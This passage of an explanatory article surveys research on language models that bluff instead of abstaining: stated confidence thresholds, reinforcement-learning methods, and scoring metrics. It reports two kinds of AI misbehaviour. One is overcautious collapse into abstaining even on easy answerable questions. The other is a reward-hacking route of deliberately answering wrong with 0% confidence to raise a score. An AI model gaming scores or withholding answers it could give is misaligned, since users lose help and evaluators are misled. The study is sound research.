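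The size of the penalty doesn't explain the different results either. RiskEval tested a wider range of penalties than the *Nature* study but found less response. RiskEval may have been harder because models had to convert the penalty into a threshold, but Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance in a small test with error penalties. When Moon gave OLMo 3 only the points for each outcome, it answered 40% of questions at a penalty of 1, 42% at 3 and 46% at 4. It should have answered fewer questions as the penalty rose, and it had made the same mistake when the prompt stated the threshold.

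Prompt wording is the best-supported explanation for why the results differ. Adding one line greatly changed the abstention rates of Moon's models, and Gemma largely ignored the threshold under one wording but responded to it under a paraphrase. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt was also unusually helpful, since it set out the comparison step by step and gave abstaining its own number. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because Moon used the same rule as Kalai and colleagues and got a different result, and Wang and colleagues' extra instruction to act on stated confidence had very little effect.

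The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models follow a stated threshold. All four models in the *Nature* study could reason at length before answering. The models in Kumaran and colleagues' study could not reason in writing before answering, but they also responded to the threshold. RiskEval tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its score on Humanity's Last Exam improved from −0.795 to −0.610, but the share of its decisions consistent with its stated confidence fell from 18% to 12%.

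Moon tested a reasoning version of OLMo 3 on 100 questions. The model abstained on 35% of them at a threshold of 0.75 and 38% at 0.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Moon counted replies that ran out of space as abstentions, and these made up 17% and 22% of the total, so the small rise may not be due to caution.

Newer models didn't consistently respond better. GPT-4o, the oldest of the commercial models, responded to the threshold, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash hardly reacted to the penalty. Size may matter more than age. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the larger relatives of those two models, abstained more as the threshold rose, though they were tested on different questions and with a different prompt. In Moon's test with a stated probability, the larger model also did better in each of three families. For example, Qwen3 scored 0.15 with 8 billion parameters and 0.46 with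 14 billion.

A larger, more knowledgeable model can also score well without responding to the threshold. OLMo 2 32B abstained on 40% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.9. It still scored 0.33 at 0.75, well above zero, because it happened to be about cautious enough for that threshold.

The commercial models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how well models released since mid-2026 follow a threshold. Testing a newer model at several thresholds, with and without Moon's extra line, would show how much of its abstention depends on the stated threshold.

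## Can a model be trained to follow any stated threshold?

Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to follow a stated threshold, so several groups have tried to teach it directly with reinforcement learning. The first attempt failed. A later group partly succeeded after finding which training step had been removing the threshold from the signal.

Most of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several responses to the same question, and a grader gives each one a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with larger changes for advantages further from zero.

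For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If two of eight responses are right, two abstain and four are wrong, the average reward is −0.25. Subtracting the average gives advantages of 1.25 for a correct answer, 0.25 for an abstention and −0.75 for a wrong answer. Abstaining becomes slightly more likely because it scored above average. If six responses are right and two abstain, the average is 0.75 and abstaining becomes less likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects during training, with abstention rising in groups that contained only errors and abstentions and falling in groups with at least one correct answer.

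GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are. This keeps the updates similar in size across questions.

### Random thresholds in the prompt

Wu and colleagues made the first direct attempt in December 2025 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, and penalised a wrong answer by the matching *t*/(1 − *t*). In theory, this should teach the model to follow the threshold, because it earns the most reward by answering exactly when *q* is above *t*.

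On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model abstained and erred at about the same rates whatever threshold the prompt stated. It abstained too much even at a threshold of 0, which often made it less accurate than a model trained in the ordinary way. At a threshold of 1, it still gave wrong answers. Wu and colleagues attributed these results to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

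Their published curves cover only 60 training steps. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with longer training, five passes through 30,000 questions, the abstention rates at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were still almost the same.

### Training the confidence instead

Wu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt. They trained the model to answer every problem and state its confidence, using the score averaged over all thresholds as the reward. Afterwards, a program withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the chosen threshold.

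Wu and colleagues also tried a version that needs no stated confidence. PPO, another form of reinforcement learning, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward a response will earn. They used the critic's prediction at the end of each response as the confidence.

The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the ratio of correct to wrong answers across all thresholds.

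| | SNR-Gain | Accuracy if it always answers | Correct answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model before training | 0.084 | 29.1% | 0.45 |
| 4B model trained only for accuracy | 0.101 | 36.1% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.207 | 68.0% | 2.61 |
| o4-mini | 0.515 | 52.7% | 1.86 |
| 4B model, confidence in each step multiplied | 0.806 | 38.5% | 1.40 |
| 4B model, logarithmic reward | 1.097 | 36.4% | 1.71 |
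| 4B model, critic | 1.202 | 38.7% | 2.10 |

Wu and colleagues' headline comparison is between their small model, which scored 0.806, and GPT-5, which scored 0.207. The small model improved far more over its own guessing, and two other versions of it did better still. But GPT-5 gave more correct answers for each wrong one, because it started from a much higher accuracy. o4-mini scored 0.515, so GPT-5 was also a fairly weak comparison. The commercial models had no special training and were only prompted to state their confidence.

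The skill partly carried over to factual questions. A version trained only on mathematics had an SNR-Gain of 0.411 on SimpleQA, up from 0.066 before training and not far below GPT-5's 0.498. Its calibration error fell from 82 to 46 percentage points, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45. That error is still large. The model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so assigning 0% confidence to every answer would have given an error of about 6 points. The critic transferred less well, with an SNR-Gain of 0.211.

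Wu and colleagues extended the method to single claims by having the model state a confidence for each step of its solution. Nobody had labelled the steps as right or wrong, so the training combined the step confidences into one for the whole solution and compared it with the final result. On individual claims in BeyondAIME, multiplying the step confidences gave an SNR-Gain of 0.183 and taking the lowest gave 0.301, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Multiplication lets a model remain overconfident about every step. Ten steps at 80% confidence multiply to 11%, which may be about right for a solution that is probably wrong, but doesn't show where the mistake is. When the lowest confidence is used, the model can reach 11% overall only by giving a step that confidence. Gemini's claims were correct far more often (89%, compared with 50–54% for the trained models), so again the small model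 was better only at separating its correct claims from its incorrect ones.

### Is an outside threshold the model's own behaviour?

Wu and colleagues' conference abstract describes the model as trained to abstain below a user's threshold, but a separate program does the abstaining. A user who receives either an answer or "I don't know" may not care which of the two made the decision.

The distinction matters when there is no such program, as when someone types "answer only if you are 90% sure" into a chat window and the model itself has to act on the number. Wu and colleagues' confidence-trained model was never given a threshold, and RiskEval showed that models often don't act on the confidence they state. "Behaviourally calibrated" therefore describes the model and program together more accurately than it describes the model alone.

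An outside threshold also can't be finer than the confidence figures it is applied to. RLCR, a similar method by Damani and colleagues, also rewards accurate stated confidence. When He and colleagues trained a model with it, the model's confidence figures were all multiples of 0.1, so moving the threshold from 0.72 to 0.78 would change nothing.

### Why the penalty disappeared

In October 2026, He and colleagues, also partly from ByteDance, traced the failure of the direct method to the division in GRPO's last step. If six of the eight responses in a group are wrong and two abstain, the group contains only two different rewards. The table gives the advantages for this example before and after the division.

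| Threshold | Penalty | Abstention, before | Wrong answer, before | Standard deviation | Abstention, after | Wrong answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.083 | −0.028 | 0.048 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6.75 | −2.25 | 3.897 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The penalty at 0.9 is 81 times the penalty at 0.1, but after the division the model gets the same push towards abstaining. This happens in every group with only two different rewards, because the reward values cancel out. If a share *ρ* of the responses earns the higher reward, the advantages are always √((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*) for those responses and −√(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)) for the rest.

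Groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of the signal. In the earlier example with two correct answers, two abstentions and four errors, abstaining has an advantage after the division of 0.30 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.89 at 0.9. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. In most of the later groups, all eight responses earned the same reward, which gives no signal. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't make the model follow the threshold.

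Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had proved a related result two months earlier in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. When a model rarely answers, most groups contain at most one answer. The division then pushes a lone correct answer up exactly as hard as it pushes a lone wrong one down, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5 wants the model to answer only above 82% confidence, but the training teaches it to answer above 50%.

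### The three changes in RLEC

He and colleagues call their method RLEC, short for reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets. It leaves out the division, so the advantages keep the values in the "before" columns.

That makes questions with high thresholds produce far larger updates than the rest, which can make training unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards at a given threshold *t* by (1 − *t*) raised to a power *b*. This shrinks the large penalties without changing the best decision, because every outcome at that threshold is scaled by the same positive number.

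| Reward | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer at *t* = 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answer at *t* = 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.1 |
| Correct answer at *t* = 0.9 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer at *t* = 0.9 | −9 | −2.85 | −0.9 |

The last change is to raise *b* steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which gives a strong signal early and smaller, more stable updates later. When He and colleagues held *b* at 0, the model soon distinguished the thresholds, but its abstention rate swung sharply. At 0.5 it began to distinguish them only after about 400 steps, and at 1 it never did. With *b* at 1, a correct answer scores exactly 1 point more than a wrong one at every threshold, so a group containing only correct and wrong answers again carries no information about the threshold.

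Leaving out the division was essential, since the model stopped distinguishing thresholds when He and colleagues put it back. The case for raising *b* gradually is weaker. Keeping *b* fixed at 0 or 0.5 gave slightly better final scores across thresholds, but the researchers preferred raising it gradually because that preserved more of the model's accuracy. They trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

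### How closely does RLEC follow the threshold?

He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied paragraphs, with the relevant paragraphs removed for some questions. The prompt stated a threshold between 0 and 0.9 but no penalty. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy among answered questions from about 68% to 81%. The behaviour of models trained with TruthRL, with Wu and colleagues' random thresholds or for accuracy alone hardly changed as the threshold rose.

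The RLEC model therefore responds to the threshold, but at 0.9 its accuracy falls about 9 percentage points short. If we treat the averages as one pool of questions, a rough estimate is that raising the threshold cut wrong answers from 26% of all questions to 10%, and correct ones from 55% to 41%. The answers it newly withheld would have been right a little under half the time, so most of them fell below the new threshold. But with a penalty of 9 points per error, the model would still score about −0.46 per question at a threshold of 0.9, which is worse than if it never answered.

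A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, came much closer. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy among answered questions fell below the threshold, counting 0 when accuracy met or exceeded it, and averaged this over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. With all the questions pooled, the average shortfall was 1.3 percentage points for the 4B model and 0.1 for the 30B model, which means the 30B model missed the 0.9 threshold by at most about 1 point. The results vary much more on individual benchmarks.

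| | 4B: accuracy when told to answer | 4B: average shortfall | 30B: accuracy when told to answer | 30B: average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92% | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 71% | 0 | 79% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 20% | 9.0 | 27% | 0 |
| HotpotQA (supplied paragraphs) | 68% | 1.0 | 67% | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science subjects) | 67% | 1.5 | 77% | 0.2 |
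| GPQA (graduate science) | 36% | 15.7 | 47% | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 14% | 25.9 | 20% | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual knowledge) | 5% | 38.1 | 8% | 36.8 |

A model that got every answer wrong would have an average shortfall of 45 points, so both models did nearly as badly as possible on SimpleQA Verified. Training improved their scores by making them answer fewer questions, but the answers they still gave were mostly wrong. This is a serious gap because models bluff most often on factual questions. He and colleagues had trained the models on mathematics and reading, and adding questions that test memory might have helped.

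The 4B model's shortfall of 9.0 on AIME is probably less serious. He et al. count accuracy as 0 when a model answers nothing, so a model that met every other threshold but abstained on all the problems at 0.9 would have a shortfall of exactly 9.0. The same convention probably explains much of RLEC's apparent advantage over RLCR at this size. RLCR's shortfall was 9.0 on four of the eight benchmarks, as it would be if the model never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more.

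A fairer comparison is the average score across thresholds, where a correct answer earns 1 − *t* points and a wrong one loses *t*. RLCR with an outside threshold did better at 4B (0.235 against 0.214), and RLEC did better at 30B (0.261 against 0.236). Stating the threshold in the prompt can therefore work about as well as applying it afterwards. It also allows finer control. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, abstention under RLEC rose steadily as He and colleagues raised the threshold in steps of 0.01, even up to 0.95, which is beyond the range used in training. When told to answer every question, the RLEC models came within a percentage point of the accuracy of models trained for accuracy alone.

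### One model for each penalty

Most earlier methods teach a model a single level of caution. Wei, Yang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied it with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

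A developer who wants several levels of caution can train several models. *Honesty over Accuracy* does this with a method called Reinforced Hesitation. On hard mathematics problems, raising the training penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 10 reduced their share from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost zero to 34%. Accuracy among answered questions reached 95.8%, above the 91% threshold that a penalty of 10 implies. On logic puzzles, each model generally scored best at or near the penalty used to train it.

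The same study trained one model on a mixture of penalties stated in the prompt. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, that model's abstention rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty alone did slightly better. According to He and colleagues, RLEC is the first successful training of a single model to follow a stated threshold. That is fair if success means a strong response, but the model trained on mixed penalties did respond slightly.

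Retraining with a different reward doesn't always change a model's caution either. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, equivalent to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Wei, Yang and colleagues had found a larger effect on CRAG, where the same three rewards produced abstention rates of 15%, 24% and 34%. TruthRL uses GRPO with division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the size of the abstention reward should have a weak and unreliable effect.

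### Collapse into constant abstention

Penalties can also teach a model to abstain on everything. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. They tracked 500 easy questions that the model had reliably answered. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering one of them fell from almost 100% to below 1%. When forced to respond, the model still got 94–97% right.

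Training on hard questions made the model abstain more often on easy ones too. Abstaining more often earned more reward on the hard questions, and learning to do so also changed how the model handled easy ones, because both depend on the same parameters. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same, the model kept answering the easy ones.

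Recovery is slow because a model that never answers gets no reward for answering. If *p* is the probability of answering, the training signal is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001. Developers often add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues proved that this pull shrinks by the same factor. A 7-billion-parameter model abstained almost every time for about 6,000 steps before it recovered. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so a developer watching only the average reward would think training was going well.

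Gao and colleagues found the same problem with TruthRL's reward. After training with it, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83% of questions and answered only 12% correctly, down from 23% before training. They instead reward abstention only when none of the sampled responses to a question is correct, and begin training with a stage that mostly rewards accuracy.

Training doesn't always collapse into abstaining on every question. TruthRL's own experiments avoided this, perhaps because the retrieved documents made more questions answerable. In Reinforced Hesitation, training led to complete abstention only at the highest penalty tested, 20. RLEC's low thresholds may protect it from collapse, since a tenth of its training examples have a threshold of 0, where abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer.

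Che and colleagues recommend avoiding the risk by making the model answer every question during training, rewarding accurate confidence, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use. They add that training must also reward correct answers separately. Otherwise, the model could improve its score on a hard question by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence.

### Control without training to abstain

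Zhang and colleagues go further and leave abstention out of training. They train a model only to answer correctly, then use a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to release. Their best estimator was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and is trained on answers marked right or wrong. Moving the confidence cut-off changes the share of questions answered without any retraining.

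They compared this with TruthRL at matched coverage, using three models and three sets of factual questions. The error rate among answered questions was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where the difference was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was very slightly better.

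Zhang and colleagues also examined why TruthRL had beaten confidence cut-offs applied to the original model, without TruthRL training. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, and 84.6% of those declined by a cut-off based on agreement among sampled answers. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing what to decline, and its lower error rate came from answering more questions correctly.

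The cut-off in this method controls how many questions the system answers. The system would follow a stated threshold of 75% confidence only if the probe's scores also matched how often the answers are right, and Moon's experiments showed that such a match can fail when the questions change.

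## What do scores that penalise bluffing measure?

Testing a model at many stated thresholds takes a lot of compute, and training it to follow them is difficult. A simpler way to discourage bluffing is to change the scoring so that low-confidence guesses lower the expected score, whether or not the model is told the rule. Such scores can be called "bluffing-resistant metrics", though this is not an established term.

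Some of these scores subtract a fixed penalty for every wrong answer. Others weight each answer by the model's stated confidence, and a few combine many thresholds or use the probabilities a model assigns to every possible answer. They differ in how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected score than abstaining, and in how much the model is told about that threshold.

### Fixed penalties

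The simplest example is the net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Anthropic uses it in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so by the break-even rule the implied threshold is 50%, and a model does best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above that.

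The best-known public version comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, with no access to search. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model abstains on *a* questions, its score is

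Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that abstains on every question scores 0. The prompt instructs the model to say when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer", but doesn't specify how much better. A model that answers only above 90% confidence follows this instruction as well as one that answers above 50%, but it will usually score lower because it withholds answers that would have earned points on average.

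A partially correct answer, such as "25" when the accepted figure is 24.8, scores 0, the same as abstaining. So does a reply that admits ignorance and then names two people who might be the answer. A model can therefore mention a guess without risking a penalty, as long as it doesn't present the guess as known.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in November 2025, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the implied threshold to one third. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the scores mean that nearly all these models did more harm than good on these questions.

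A net score combines knowledge and caution, so a low score can't show which of them a model lacks. A model with 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones out of 100 scores 20, and so does a model with 20 correct answers and 80 abstentions.

### The "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis also publishes a figure that is meant to isolate the tendency to guess:

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

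The rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate differs from the share of the model's answers that are false, which is what the name suggests. Three invented models, each asked 100 questions, show the difference.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
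|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 82 |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 0 |
| Model C | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 10 |

Model A has by far the highest hallucination rate, although it makes the fewest errors and 92% of its answers are correct. On the few questions it can't answer correctly, it nearly always guesses. Model B's hallucination rate is 25%, even though only half of its answers are correct.

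Model C differs from Model B only in correctly answering ten questions on which Model B abstained. It is strictly better, but its hallucination rate is 29% rather than 25% because the denominator is smaller. Replacing an abstention with an answer can never lower the rate, even when the answer is right, so the surest way to minimise it is to abstain on every question. On its own, the rate implies a threshold of 100%, and it is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

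Real results show the same pattern. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% in the original test but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that about 22% of its responses were wrong, so its answers were more often wrong than right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, took first place on the index in November 2025 with a score of 13 and an accuracy of 53%, despite a hallucination rate of 88%.

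In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a version of 3,000 questions and, according to its methodology page, renamed the index the Net Score. The page also says that the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy. The remaining figures in the table were calculated from the formulas.

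| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but made more than four times as many errors, so which model scores higher depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would lead by about nine points. The two would tie at a penalty of roughly half a point, and at the actual penalty of 1, Gemini leads by eight. Neither model was told the penalty, so the comparison can't show how either would have behaved at a different one. The figures predate Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which were the top three models on Artificial Analysis' overall index in mid-November.

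That overall index doesn't use the net score. Accuracy on these questions contributes 10% of it, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes another 5%. With this combination, a correct answer can lower a model's total. Model A in the invented example would get 9 points for accuracy and 1 for its hallucination rate of 80%. If it correctly answered one of the two questions on which it had abstained, its accuracy would rise to 91% but its hallucination rate would rise to 89%, and its total would fall from 10 points to about 9.7. The two parts together therefore imply no single threshold, because whether an extra answer raises the expected total depends on how many questions the model has already got right and wrong.

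### Weighting answers by stated confidence

A net score deducts one point for a wrong answer whether the model was 51% or 99% confident in it. A tester can distinguish these cases by asking the model for its confidence and making both the reward and the penalty depend on it.

The behaviour that a confidence-weighted score encourages depends on the points attached to each level. Suppose a model states its confidence from 0 to 4, and earns that many points if its answer is correct or loses that many if it is wrong. If the probability of being right is *q*, stating a confidence of *k* earns *k*(2*q* − 1) points on average. This is highest at *k* = 4 when *q* is above one half, and at *k* = 0 when *q* is below one half. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore claim full confidence, and the levels in between have no use. The implied threshold is again 50%, above which the model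 has a reason to overstate its confidence.

To make the middle levels worth using, the penalties have to grow faster than the rewards. The invented scale below achieves this, and includes expected scores for a model that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Expected score at *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7 | −3 | 4.0 |
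| 3 | 9 | −6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 10 | −10 | 4.0 |

Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains 2 points if the answer is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when *q* is above 60%. The other steps do so above 20%, 40% and 80%. Each step works like a separate decision to answer or abstain, so a five-level scale contains four thresholds. The best strategy is to pick the level that matches the true chance of being right, which here is level 3.

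A model can follow that strategy reliably only if the prompt states how points are awarded. A request for "confidence from 0 to 4" doesn't specify whether level 3 means 60% or 90%, so a model that used the levels consistently but misinterpreted them would lose points.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

As the number of levels grows, a confidence-weighted score becomes a score over every threshold. In April 2026, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed such a score, the Behavioral Alignment Score, in *BAS*. The model answers every question and states a confidence *s*. For someone with a threshold *t*, the scoring rule treats the answer as used if *s* is at least *t* and as ignored otherwise, then applies the OpenAI preprint's penalties.

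Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this gives

- *s* points if the answer is correct
- *s* + ln(1 − *s*) points if it is wrong.

If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*). Its slope in *s* is 1 − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*), which is zero when *s* = *q*, so reporting the true probability gives the highest expected score.

The score is harsher on overconfidence than on underconfidence. Take an answer with a 50% chance of being right.

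| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 | −0.25 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 | −1.31 |

Stating 10% instead of the honest 50% lowers the average score by 0.11 points, while stating 90% lowers it by 0.40. The Brier score and log loss, another common score for probabilities, would penalise these two errors equally. The difference here comes from the penalties for wrong answers. Someone who trusts the 90% figure will use the answer even at a threshold of 0.9, where it loses 4 points on average. Trusting the 10% figure means ignoring an answer worth using, but that gives up less than half a point at any threshold.

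The Oxford group asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1, for an answer and a confidence figure. No single threshold applies, and the model never has to decide whether to abstain. A model that stated 0% confidence every time would score 0.

All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini, and above zero on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test on which they got 75–92% right. On competition mathematics, some scored above zero and others below. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss got 75% of the problems right and scored 0.57, while GPT-4o got 12% right and scored −5.06. Mistral's small model got 5% right but scored higher than GPT-4o, at −1.68, because it was less confident in its errors.

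The Behavioral Alignment Score can distinguish models that get similar results on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium model had almost the same accuracy (19% and 20%), expected calibration error (68% and 69%) and area under the risk–coverage curve (0.75 and 0.74), but their Behavioral Alignment Scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Both models were far too confident, but Llama gave confidence close to 100% for more of its wrong answers.

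That difference may not deserve so much weight. A wrong answer loses 3.6 points at a stated confidence of 99% but 5.9 points at 99.9%. A language model's choice between "99%" and "99.9%" may be partly habit, yet it can change the result more than many correct answers do.

The group's own experiments show this sensitivity to wording. When they asked the models to list three candidate answers with a probability for each, and used the most likely one, Llama's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25 while accuracy barely changed. Adjusting the stated probabilities to fit a set of questions with known answers raised the score to 0.024. But most of that gain requires no insight into individual questions. If Llama had stated its overall accuracy of 19.4% for every answer, the formula would give a score of about 0.020. The adjustment removed the penalty for overconfidence, but the adjusted probabilities still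 did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### The Distributional Correctness Score

All the scores so far use one answer and, at most, one confidence figure. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (Burns, 2025) instead uses the probability a model gives to every option in a multiple-choice question, including an added "I don't know". This is meant to distinguish the probability a model gives to wrong answers from the probability it gives to "I don't know".

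Let *p* be the probability on the correct option, *W* the total on the wrong options and *k* the probability on "I don't know". In its default form, the score is

(*p* − *W*) × (1 − *k*).

The score runs from −1, when the model puts all its probability on wrong options, to 1, when it puts all of it on the correct option. Putting all of it on "I don't know" scores 0.

In Burns's main example, C is the correct answer and two models each give it 40%.

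| | A | B | C | D | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt on wrong answers | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | −0.19 |
| Doubt on "I don't know" | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | 0.12 |

For the first row, *W* is 0.59, so the score is (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.188. For the second, it is (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.116. Both models would choose C, so each would get a full point under both ordinary accuracy and the net score.

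The default form implies a threshold of 50%. A tester can change the threshold to *t* by multiplying *W* by *t*/(1 − *t*), the same penalty that Kalai and colleagues use. Burns didn't tell the models about these weights in the experiments.

A model scores higher for putting its doubt on "I don't know" than on wrong answers, but reporting honest probabilities doesn't maximise its score. Suppose a model gives A a 60% chance of being right and B 40%. If it reports those probabilities, it scores 0.2 when A is right and −0.2 when B is, for an expected score of 0.04. If it puts 100% on A, its expected score is 0.20. The best strategy is to put everything on the most likely answer when its chance is above 50%, and everything on "I don't know" otherwise. A model that maximised this score would therefore answer and abstain on the same questions as one that maximised the net score, and its reported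 probabilities wouldn't show how sure it was.

Burns acknowledges that this is not a proper scoring rule and defends the choice. Burns argues that because each question has a fixed answer, it is meaningless to ask a model how often an option is correct. The argument is weak, because calibration concerns many questions together. Even if every question has a fixed answer, 70% of the answers a model was 70% sure of can still be correct.

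Burns tested six models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. All six scored below zero on half of the benchmarks. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. The scores look worse than they are because they are on a different scale from accuracy. A model that answered 67.8% of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly would have a net score of only 0.36.

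The score also depends on the number of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the options scores −0.5 when there are four and 0 when there are two. The six benchmarks on which every model scored below zero mostly offer four or more options, and most of the scores close to zero came from benchmarks with two. On GPQA, which has four options, five of the six models scored between −0.39 and −0.45, not much better than an even spread. A negative score can therefore mean that a model puts high probability on a wrong answer, or that it spreads its probability across the options and puts too little on "I don't know".

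On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B had a net score of almost zero but a Distributional Correctness Score of −0.34 for the same responses. Its top choices were right about as often as they were wrong, but it also gave a lot of probability to wrong options it didn't choose. If a system always gives the most likely answer, the user never sees those options, but if it samples, some of that probability will turn into wrong answers.

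Burns suggests repeating the test with many different weights and stating them in the prompt, to see whether models change their behaviour accordingly. That would make the Distributional Correctness Score a test of behavioural calibration, but Burns leaves the experiment to future work.

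## Which captures honest uncertainty better?

A model expresses its uncertainty honestly if it conveys the confidence it actually has. Suppose it is 60% confident that someone was born in 1958. Replying "probably 1958, but I'm not sure" would be honest. A flat "1958" would overstate its confidence, and "I have no idea" would understate it. The first reply would still be honest if the right year turned out to be 1957.

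Most scores mix honesty with accuracy and caution. A model can answer most questions correctly and still bluff on the rest, and one that can answer only a few can be honest by admitting it. Caution is how confident a model must be before it answers, and two honest models can set that level differently.

### What does a direct test of honesty need?

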